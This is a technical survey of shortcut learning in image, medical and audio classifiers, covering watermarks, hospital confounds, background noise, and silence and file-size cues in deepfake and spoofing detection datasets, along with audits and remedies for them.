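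Lapuschkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a deep network on the same photographs. Its output hardly changed when they removed the tag, but it had a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the developers' preparation code added borders to the others. On aeroplane pictures these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network used them to recognise the class. Filling the borders differently strongly affected its output. Nobody could have found this cue by looking through the original photographs, because they didn't contain the borders.

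A more widespread mark appears in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes that developers have used to train many standard networks. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training pictures of cartons have Chinese text across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has this text, and ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. The official test therefore already measured accuracy on cartons without the mark, but a low score on one class in 1,000 hardly affects the average.

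Li and colleagues then laid transparent Chinese text over every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. They repeated the test on models with other architectures and training data, including some trained on billions of images. All lost overall accuracy, by 10.7 points on average, but became more accurate on cartons.

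The fall in overall accuracy overstates the importance of the carton shortcut. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only about 7.6 points, so most of its new errors probably had another cause. The text covers part of the object and also affects other classes. The gain on cartons is better evidence of the shortcut, because text across the middle should make a carton harder to recognise.

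Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for the other affected classes. They stamped random strings of seven characters on 998 ImageNet pictures and measured, for 20 pretrained networks, how well each class score separated stamped pictures from clean ones. Chinese characters raised the scores for monitors, brooms, aprons and safes, among others. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. Latin letters had a weaker effect, and the classes that responded most, such as "web site" and "book jacket", were those where writing is part of the object.

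Developers often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and its sensitivity to Chinese text can carry over to the new task. Bykov and colleagues kept the internal features of a pretrained DenseNet-161 and trained only a new last layer on a different photo collection. The new classes also responded to Chinese text. Ignoring the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the text reduced this response considerably, and ignoring up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. A fake-image detector built on a pretrained network could inherit such a sensitivity even if its own training pictures contain no watermarks. The watermarks that some generators add are another cue it could use.

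Pretraining on much larger collections reduced the problem but did not remove it. CLIP was trained on web images paired with captions, not on ImageNet's labels, but the overlaid text still raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found the same marked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that text marks that caused errors in CLIP did not reduce the accuracy of DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, and suggests that DINOv2 never learned to attend to text. That can't be the whole explanation, because MoCo v3 was also trained without captions and lost 20.7 points in Li and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different marks.

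### Classes from different places

When classes come from different institutions, images can contain a spurious cue without any visible mark. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiology reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network trained on both reached an AUC of 93.1% on new X-rays from the same institutions, but only 81.5% on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

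The 93.1% is misleading even for the two original institutions. The network scored 80.5% within Mount Sinai alone and 73.3% within NIH alone. The pooled figure is higher than both because the AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative X-ray, and these can come from different institutions. At those rates of pneumonia, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set match a positive X-ray from Mount Sinai with a negative one from NIH. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gets all of those pairs right. It also gets half credit for the roughly 25% of pairs that come from a single institution, because it ties on them. That adds up to an AUC of about 86%, and Zech and colleagues measured 86.1% for this method.

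Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and these tokens differ between hospitals, so they can reveal the source. Masking the tokens would not have been enough to hide the source, because the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. They suspect that the hospitals took, processed or compressed the images differently.

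To check that the unequal rates caused the problem, they drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each institution. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the two institutions changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% / 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% / 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
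| 1% / 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

When the rates were equal, the gap between the two tests disappeared. The images still showed which hospital they came from, but the hospital no longer predicted the label. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of its X-rays were positive. The original pooled network, at 81.5%, did better in Indiana than networks trained on one institution (72.5% and 75.6%). More data from more institutions helped, but by much less than the score from the two home institutions suggested.

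Classifiers can find shortcuts even in data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognizing the department could help a network predict it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered these differences only after looking through the images by hand.

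They also describe a shortcut that would work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the condition itself. It could pass tests on data from many hospitals and still be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no tube yet.

Early COVID-19 X-ray datasets had the same problem in a more extreme form. Developers took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so every difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications and web pages, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half their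 performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region.

DeGrave and colleagues then considered other explanations for the gap. It remained when they used simpler models, and when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. The second check matters because many people with a positive laboratory test have clear lungs. Heat maps pointed to the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million and divided the odds for the positive patient by nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This test used only one pair of images, so the sizes of these effects may not be typical.

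Drawing both classes from one region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the Valencia data also did well on held-out images and poorly on images from elsewhere. The negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, in different years. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a test at a new hospital can overstate a network's accuracy, since some shortcuts work there as well. For example, a network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, and if more men than women are positive at both hospitals, relying on sex will raise its scores at both.

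A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable X-ray models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast alone separated the classes in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists. Three datasets curated by medical professionals did not have these two shortcuts. One of the three, BIMCV, comes from the Valencia project that supplied DeGrave's positive X-rays, so a dataset without these two shortcuts may still contain others.

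Photo collections, like hospitals, leave recognisable traces in their images. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the exercise with modern networks and three very large collections, chosen for their diversity to make the task hard. Working from one picture at a time, the networks identified the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, against 33% for guessing.

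*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traces some of the differences to how the three collections were assembled. One is a lightly filtered collection from Flickr, with many outdoor scenes and pictures of people. The other two came from web pages in general and contain more advertisements and diagrams. One of these was filtered to keep images resembling ImageNet's, which probably explains why it has the fewest different objects per image.

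If a fake-image detector's real and fake training images come from different sources, it could score well just by recognising the source.

### Things that appear together

Some correlations, such as the one between cows and grass, exist before anybody collects data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example of a commercial image-tagging service that recognised cows in a pasture but missed cows on a beach. Its main experiments used images from automatic wildlife cameras, each of which photographs the same background for months. Classifiers made many more errors at camera sites that were not in the training data.

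Texture is another cue that classifiers can use as a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time. After training on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which makes texture useless for predicting the label, the same network chose the shape 81% of the time.

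Newer models classify by shape more often, as people do. Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, did so for 87% of such pictures in 2023. A model that relies on shape can still use other shortcuts. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures gained 52 points on cartons from the overlaid text, while the ordinary one gained 40. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) also found that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Texture is sometimes a useful cue, and a fake-image detector that didn't use it would probably miss the faint patterns left by upsampling.

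Audio classifiers can also rely on background sound. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that have to learn a new class of sound from a handful of examples. All the examples of a class share a background, and the test clips have a different one. Leading methods failed badly when the background changed, including those built on large pretrained audio models. The benchmark mixes its sounds artificially, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary recordings cause this failure. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses clips from AudioSet, a large labelled collection, to study cases in which one sound event regularly accompanies another.

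### Recording conditions in audio

Background noise caused one of the clearest failures in speech classification. The Pitt corpus contains recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people describing a picture, and hundreds of studies cite it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, became suspicious because a standard speech model reached 97.2% accuracy on the Pitt corpus but only about 80% on similar data. They then trained the model on different parts of the Pitt recordings and of Mandarin recordings of the same task. The table gives accuracy before and after they reduced steady background noise and scaled all files to the same peak volume.

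| Part of the recording | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

Silence gave the best result on the original Pitt recordings. Pauses in speech could be a symptom, but Liu and colleagues joined each recording's silent stretches together, which removes most of the information about individual pauses. They also trained the model on the participants' speech and tested it only on the interviewers' speech, and it still identified the participants' diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy.

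After cleaning, silence was almost useless for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Of the 267 participants whose recordings Liu and colleagues used, 168 had the disease, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. Accuracy on the Mandarin recordings hardly changed, which suggests that cleaning removed little real information about the disease. These findings also put earlier results in doubt. One study that Liu and colleagues cite reported 94.2% accuracy on the original Pitt recordings, while four entries in public challenges that used cleaned versions reported between 72.9% and 79.2%. Liu and colleagues blame background noise and other recording conditions, but they did not establish why these differed between patients and healthy participants.

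Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same effect in five other collections of clinical speech. They report that classifiers often scored at least as well on silence as on full recordings, though their tables support this much more for some collections than for others. The scores below are for one of the three sets of features they tried. They are weighted F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and are averaged over the classes.

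| Collection | Label | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired articulation) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

TORGO is the strongest case of a shortcut. Classifiers scored higher on silence than on the full recordings with all three sets of features, and they still scored 0.92 on silence after all the files were made equally loud. However, TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set of one fifth contains only three people. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, and the classifier had to name the place of recording, so its result shows that silence identifies the place but is not evidence about diagnosis. In DAIC-WOZ, 76%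 of the participants are not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. None of the DAIC-WOZ scores is far above that, so there is little performance for a shortcut to explain. MDVR-KCL shows no sign of the effect on unprocessed recordings. Jouaiti and Ma say that they did not identify the cues or show that all of the performance came from those cues.

Differences between the people recorded can create shortcuts as much as differences in where they were recorded. During the pandemic, several groups claimed that a program could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (2024), Coppock and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in Britain with laboratory test results. Their classifiers reached an AUC of 84.6%. But infected participants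 were much more likely to have symptoms than uninfected ones, and a classifier can detect that somebody is ill without identifying the illness. Filtering out noise would not have revealed this problem, because the cue was in the coughs themselves. When Coppock and colleagues compared infected and uninfected people who matched in symptoms and other characteristics, the AUC fell to 61.9%.

Music researchers encountered the problem earlier. In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), Sturm tested three systems with excellent scores at tasks such as naming a song's genre. When he altered the sound in ways that should not matter to the task, such as filtering it slightly, the systems' answers changed. He concluded that they had achieved their scores without using musical knowledge.

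### Cases that did not happen as told

The best-known example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work perfectly until somebody noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. Versions of the story differ in their details, and nobody has traced it to an actual experiment.

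For *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), which introduced a method for explaining a classifier's decisions, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a flawed classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then asked students whether they trusted the classifier, before and after showing them the explanations. The example shows that explanations can help people notice a shortcut, but it is not evidence that shortcuts arise by themselves. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions wolves and huskies alongside the PASCAL VOC horses without distinguishing planted shortcuts from those that arise by themselves.

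The example of the cows and camels has changed in a similar way. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it as a thought experiment, but Liu and colleagues write that Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network that classified green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Descriptions of Clever Hans have also changed. Steinmann and colleagues write that the horse read the questioners' facial expressions, whereas Pfungst's experiments identified a movement of the head.

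## Guessing the label from file size and silence before any training

Somebody could have found several of these cues before training a network, by trying to guess the labels from simple facts about the files. Such an audit is cheap and needs no detector:

1. List every property that collecting or processing the files could have made unequal between the classes. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, suggest duration, file size, bitrate, resolution, frame rate, codec and audio encoding. For sound, the length of the silence at each end and the peak volume belong on the list too.
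2. Rank the files by each property alone and compute the AUC. A result of 20% is as much a warning as 80%, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other.
3. Train a small classifier, such as logistic regression or a shallow decision tree, on all the properties together, and test it on held-back files. This catches combinations of properties, and also differences that a ranking misses. If every fake lasts exactly 10 seconds and the real clips range evenly from 5 to 15, ranking by duration gives an AUC of 50%, but a tree can pick out the fakes almost perfectly.
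4. Repeat both steps for each generator and each source of real material, because a cue that affects only one of them can disappear in the average.

Any result clearly above chance is a warning, and the margin needed depends on the number of files. With m real and n fake files, the AUC of a score unrelated to the label varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). With 1,000 of each, it stays within about 2.5 points of 50% in 95% of cases. With 70 of each, the margin is about 10 points. The true margin is usually wider because files from the same speaker or camera resemble each other. Someone who checks twenty properties should also expect one to fall outside the margin by chance.

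The trivial classifier's score is the minimum a detector should beat, because a detector that scores no higher gives no evidence that it can do anything more. The audit does not show whether a particular detector uses the cue.

### File size in three video collections

Astrid and Foteinopoulou tried the audit on three collections of real and fake video. The largest, AV-Deepfake1M, was the dataset for the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge. It has over a million videos of more than 2,000 people, and its fakes alter only parts of a clip, in the picture, the sound or both.

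Their first score uses nothing but the size of the file, s, in megabytes. They subtract the smallest size in the training set and divide by the range of sizes there:

y′ = (s − s<sub>min</sub>)/(s<sub>max</sub> − s<sub>min</sub>).

They then set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. If the training files ran from 1 to 21 MB, a 6 MB video would score 0.25 and a 30 MB video would score 1. A higher score means "more likely fake", because the fakes tended to be larger than their real sources. The scaling hardly affects AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Scaling preserves that order except for ties among files outside the training range. On the validation set, the score had an AUC of 70.13%.

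Longer videos make larger files, which hides part of the difference between real and fake videos. Suppose a real video lasts 10 seconds at 0.3 MB per second and a fake lasts 6 seconds at 0.4 MB per second. The real file is larger (3 MB against 2.4 MB), so the fake ranks higher only when size is divided by duration. Astrid and Foteinopoulou did this division and also trained small classifiers on size and duration. The table shows the AUCs for 1M-Deepfakes and for FakeAVCeleb, an older collection of manipulated celebrity videos.

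| Score | 1M-Deepfakes, validation | FakeAVCeleb |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 70.13% | 66.34% |
| Size per second | 91.20% | 85.73% |
| Logistic regression trained on 1M-Deepfakes | 90.73% | 84.86% |
| Logistic regression trained on FakeAVCeleb | 86.52% | 85.61% |
| Support vector classifier trained on FakeAVCeleb | 47.16% | 41.20% |
| The same, with the classes weighted equally | 85.91% | 84.78% |

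The FakeAVCeleb test set has only 70 real and 70 fake videos, but even 66% is too high to be explained by chance. The support vector classifier, trained on 430 real videos and 18,018 fakes, missed the cue until Astrid and Foteinopoulou gave the two classes equal weight. A near-chance result in an audit therefore rules out a property as a shortcut only if the trivial classifier had a fair opportunity to learn it.

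A logistic regression trained on either collection works almost as well on the other. Developers often test a detector on a collection it wasn't trained on to see whether it generalises, but with these two collections, that test would not reveal that a detector had learned the size difference or whatever causes it.

The third collection, DFDC, came from an earlier deepfake detection challenge. File size alone gave an AUC of 49.97% on it. This is weak evidence by itself, because size alone also missed much of the difference in 1M-Deepfakes, but a plot of size against duration showed no clear separation in DFDC either. Fake videos therefore don't generally have larger files.

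The study doesn't show that any detector uses the difference in file size. A detector normally receives decoded frames and sound, not the number of bytes on the disk. If the fakes are larger because somebody saved them again with different compression settings, the decoded frames may carry traces of those settings, and forensic researchers have used such traces to detect repeated compression. If the extra bytes come from the way the file packages its streams, decoding removes them. Astrid and Foteinopoulou did not establish the cause, but an extra round of saving is plausible because both collections make their fakes from existing videos. To find out whether the size difference matters, they suggest re-encoding the files under controlled settings, or testing detectors on real and fake videos matched for file size.

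### Extra silence in replayed speech

Researchers have studied silence in much more depth than file size, starting with a suspicious score and moving on to experiments on trained detectors. This work began with the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, which had two tasks. The fakes in the physical access task were replays, in which an attacker plays a recording of somebody's voice to a system that checks identity by voice. The organisers simulated these replays by computer. The logical access task covered synthetic speech and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's.

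Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, entered both tasks. For the replay task they trained the same network twice, once on the first 4 seconds of each recording and once on the last 4. On the development set, the first version had an EER of 10.77% and the second 5.98%. A replay should be no easier to detect from its end than from its beginning, so they examined recordings the second network had classified confidently. The fakes tended to end with a longer run of samples that were exactly zero.

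Chettri and colleagues then removed this silence from the training recordings, the test recordings or both. They tested the network and two Gaussian mixture models (an older statistical method) adapted from the challenge's baselines. The table gives the EERs.

| Detector | Silence kept | Removed from test only | Removed from training only | Removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the last 4 seconds | 5.98% | 19.8% | 11.20% | 12.85% |
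| First mixture model | 9.18% | 13.27% | 54.76% | 41.09% |
| Second mixture model | 10.06% | 15.59% | 57.98% | 58.71% |

Removing the silence from the test recordings more than tripled the network's error. Retraining it without silence brought the error down to 12.85%, so the recordings contained other evidence that the network had not been using. The mixture models' performance dropped less when only the test recordings lacked silence, but after training without silence they did only slightly better than chance, or worse than chance. Chettri and colleagues suggest that, in the speech alone, the simulated replays were too similar to the originals for these models to tell them apart.

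On the official evaluation set, the network trained on the last 4 seconds had an EER of 5.75%, compared with 6.11% for the same team's combination of nine models. The comparison is not quite fair, because a bug made one of the nine guess at random on that set. The combination was slightly ahead on the challenge's main measure, which also counts the errors of the system that checks identity (0.1492 against 0.1577, where lower is better). Anyone choosing between the two by EER would have picked the single network, which relied heavily on silence. The team reported the problem to the organisers.

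### Missing silence in synthetic speech

In the logical access task, the real recordings have longer silences than the fake ones. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to how developers train text-to-speech systems. They usually trim silence from the training recordings because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the finished system starts speaking at once.

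Müller and colleagues gave a small network only the length of each recording's opening silence. It reached an EER of 15.12% on the evaluation set and 31.09% on the development set. It did better on the evaluation set because that set has more synthesis systems that leave almost no silence. Rubio and colleagues measured a smaller difference in opening silence in the 2021 edition, but the cue remained. The same network had EERs of 19.93% and 17.42% on preliminary portions of that edition's logical access and deepfake data.

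Müller and colleagues also trained three ordinary detectors on the sound itself. With whole, untrimmed recordings, the detectors had EERs between 5.87% and 8.33% on the evaluation set. When they trimmed the silence, used random 2.4-second slices, or did both, no detector had an EER below 19%. The slices also give a detector less speech to judge, so silence may not explain all of the increase.

Testing on the development set alone would not have revealed the problem. Its fakes come from the same synthesis systems as the training fakes, and one of the three models, a convolutional network, still had an EER of 0.68% on it after trimming. On the evaluation set, where most of the synthesis systems are new, the same network's EER rose from 7.48% before trimming to 26.27% after. Much of its apparent ability to recognise fakes from new systems seems to have come from silence.

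In another test, the error rate of a recurrent network trained on untrimmed recordings rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when silence was removed only from the evaluation recordings. The error rate of RawNet2, a network that reads the raw sound wave and served as a baseline for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from its training data. They also gave detectors the length of the silence as an extra input, but this brought no improvement. They suspect that the detectors were already extracting it.

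### How the challenge organisers responded

For the 2021 edition, the organisers hid extra recordings in the test set without telling participants. They had used a program to remove everything it did not recognise as speech from these recordings. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the organisers' account of the challenge, reports that the ten best systems in each task did worse on them. In the logical access and deepfake tasks, performance fell more for text-to-speech than for voice conversion. This is consistent with the systems relying on silence, since voice conversion starts from a recording and preserves its pauses. The hidden recordings did not count towards the rankings, so relying on silence did not hurt a team's position. For the replay task, the organisers also cut silences longer than 0.3 seconds at either end.

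In the deepfake task, the cue made systems less accurate on speech from new sources. On a preliminary test set, 23 of 33 systems had EERs below 10%, and the best was below 1%. On the final set, every system had an EER above 15%. The final set added speech from two voice conversion challenges, VCC 2018 and VCC 2020, and the new real recordings caused most of the increase in error. When the real speech came only from the 2019 edition, the best system had an EER of 0.55% against all the fakes. Its EER was 23.39% with real speech from VCC 2018 and 16.98% with real speech from VCC 2020.

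The organisers then ran a trivial baseline that scored each recording by the share of it that contains no speech. Against all the fakes, the baseline had an EER of 10.36% for the 2019 real speech, 44.17% for VCC 2018 and 51.14% for VCC 2020. It also separated the 2019 real speech from the VCC real speech, with EERs of 11.90% and 14.00%, though both are real. A detector trained on the 2019 data could therefore learn that real speech has long pauses and then flag genuine recordings whose pauses somebody had trimmed. This explanation fits the results only roughly, because silence is least informative for VCC 2020, yet the best system handled that speech better than VCC 2018. The organisers conclude that silence probably explains part of the failure.

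### Leading silence in fake videos

The cue is reversed in two widely used audio-visual collections, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, which also have the file-size difference. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, measured how long each soundtrack takes to exceed a very low volume. Real videos have some noise from the first instant, while fakes start with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence. Nobody would hear this, but ranking videos by the length of the silence gives an AUC of 98.4% in FakeAVCeleb and 98.2% in AV-Deepfake1M. Ranking them by the loudest sample in the first 30 milliseconds works just as well. In FakeAVCeleb, the silence at the end gives an AUC of over 99%.

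Smeu and colleagues guess that the synthetic soundtrack is slightly shorter than the picture and that the software fills the gap with silence. In FakeAVCeleb, this silence perfectly separates real videos from fakes with a synthetic voice and a real picture, but the score is only 62.4% for fakes with a real voice and a fake picture. DFDC and another collection, AVLips, have no such silence, and Smeu and colleagues think this is because the sound in both is real.

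To test whether detectors use the silence, the detectors were trained on the original videos and tested on trimmed ones, with whole video frames cut so that sound and picture stayed in sync. MDS, which looks for mismatches between sound and picture, fell from 99.2% to 54.9% on AV-Deepfake1M and from 90.4% to 73.8% on FakeAVCeleb. RawNet2 fell from 99.9% on both datasets to 88.1% on AV-Deepfake1M and 97.3% on FakeAVCeleb. FakeAVCeleb has more synthetic audio to detect, because the whole soundtrack is synthetic, while AV-Deepfake1M replaces only a few words in each clip.

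Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, checked FakeAVCeleb one manipulation at a time and found the silence in every type with a synthetic voice. In DeepSpeak v1, a newer collection they also examined, most videos begin with some silence, and its length is similar overall for real and fake videos. But two lip-synchronising methods, Wav2Lip and Retalking, account for most of the videos with the shortest silences. Comparing all real videos with all fakes would probably have missed this difference. Klemt and colleagues also trained a detector that always started at the beginning of the clip, and trimming the test videos lowered its AUC on Wav2Lip and Retalking by 4 to 9 points.

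Their remedy is to start each training clip at a random point in the video, so that few clips include the opening silence and the detector has little opportunity to learn it. On FakeAVCeleb, when one version of their detector trained on the beginning of each video, its average AUC was 95.2% on the original test videos but only 79.5% once the opening silence was trimmed. With random starts, it scored 93.9% on the original videos and 93.7% on the trimmed ones. Random starts work because this silence is at the very beginning, and they would not help with a difference that runs through the whole recording.

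### Training on real videos only

Trimming and random starts both require someone to have noticed the silence. To handle cues that nobody has noticed, Smeu and colleagues propose training only on real videos. Without fakes in its training data, the detector cannot learn what distinguishes the fakes in that collection, so it learns what real videos have in common and flags departures from it.

Their detector, AVH-Align, learns how sound and picture go together. AV-HuBERT, a model pretrained on talking faces, turns each moment of sound and each frame of picture into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network then gives a score Φ<sub>ik</sub> for how well the sound at moment i matches the picture at moment k. From these scores comes a probability that the sound belongs to the picture at the same moment rather than to one of the neighbouring frames:

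p<sub>i</sub> = exp(Φ<sub>ii</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(Φ<sub>ik</sub>),

where the sum covers a window of 30 frames. Training raises the average of log p<sub>i</sub> over real videos. At test time, a low Φ<sub>ii</sub> means that sound and picture do not fit, and the detector combines the values for all frames in a way that gives the worst mismatches the most weight.

For comparison, Smeu and colleagues trained the same network on labelled real and fake videos. They also tested AVAD and SpeechForensics, two earlier detectors that learn only from real videos. The table gives AUCs on the original and trimmed test videos.

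| Detector | Trained on | FakeAVCeleb | Trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVH-Align | Real only | 94.6% | 94.6% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| SpeechForensics | Real only | 98.8% | 98.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| AVAD | Real only | 84.5% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Same network, with labels | FakeAVCeleb | 99.2% | 99.2% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| Same network, with labels | AV-Deepfake1M | 77.5% | 70.8% | 100.0% | 83.1% |

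Trimming the silence hardly affects the detectors trained on real videos. The network trained on labelled AV-Deepfake1M videos loses 17 points on that dataset. Its frame-by-frame scores explain the drop, because it always marked the opening frame as fake, with more confidence than the frames that had actually been altered. A simpler, linear version trained on FakeAVCeleb scored 85.9% on AV-Deepfake1M before trimming and 66.6% after. The two datasets share the silence cue, so the untrimmed test could not reveal that the classifier relied on it, and the higher score looked like good generalisation.

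Training only on real videos helps mainly with fakes from an unfamiliar source, and can make a detector less accurate on fakes from a familiar one. On trimmed AV-Deepfake1M videos, AVH-Align and the version trained with labels are level. On trimmed FakeAVCeleb videos, a detector trained on labelled FakeAVCeleb videos beats AVH-Align by almost 5 points, while one trained on labelled AV-Deepfake1M videos is worse than AVH-Align by 24. AVH-Align also learned from about five times as many real videos as the version trained on labelled AV-Deepfake1M videos. With the same number of real videos, its AUCs on the untrimmed collections were 89.1% and 82.5%.

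A detector trained only on real videos can also find only faults in the properties it has learned to model. AVH-Align, for example, would probably miss a fake whose lips and voice match well. Smeu and colleagues found high mismatch scores even in unaltered stretches, which they attribute to separating the audio and video and rejoining them. If they are right, AVH-Align could flag a real video processed the same way, and some of its success may come from detecting that processing rather than manipulation. Real-only training removes the incentive to learn a confound, but a confound can still affect the score if it resembles the fault the detector looks for.

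On the official test set of AV-Deepfake1M, AVH-Align scored 85.24% and the best earlier detector scored 68.68%. The version of AVH-Align trained with labels scored 99.90%, and the rule that only measures opening silence scored 98.44%. The two that use the silence therefore rank above every detector that does not.

### Crossing trimmed and untrimmed audio

A detector may do worse on trimmed recordings because it relied on the silence, or because trimming makes the recordings harder for any detector to judge. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separated these explanations by training some detectors on untrimmed speech and others on trimmed speech, then testing each detector on both.

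In the evaluation set of the ASVspoof 2019 logical access task, the median opening silence is 0.77 seconds for real speech and 0.05 seconds for fake. A logistic regression using only the lengths of the opening and closing silence had an equal error rate (EER) of 18.82%, or 23.40% with a stricter definition of silence. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from public sources, the same classifiers had EERs between 49% and 58%. The fakes in that collection have a longer median opening silence than the real speech (0.24 seconds against 0.00), so a rule learned from the ASVspoof data is useless or slightly misleading there.

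Elabid and Arar built their detectors on WavLM Base, a pretrained speech model with 12 layers, which they left unchanged. They summarised each layer's output over time in two ways and trained a small classifier on each summary, which makes 24 configurations. For the trimmed versions, they removed sound at either end that was more than 40 decibels below the loudest part. The table gives the EERs for one of the two fourth-layer configurations.

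| Training speech | ASVspoof 2019, untrimmed | ASVspoof 2019, trimmed | In-the-Wild, untrimmed | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.48% | 7.75% | 18.26% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

Trimming the silence from the ASVspoof test speech added 6.3 points of error for the detector trained with silence, but only 0.6 for the one trained without it. Trimming by itself therefore does little harm, and most of the 6.3 points reflect what the first detector had learned. Across the 24 configurations, trimming only the test speech added between 6.3 and 19.9 points. When Elabid and Arar trimmed both the training and test speech, error rose most on fakes from A10, a text-to-speech system, with EERs going from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%. Error fell slightly on fakes from A17, a voice conversion system.

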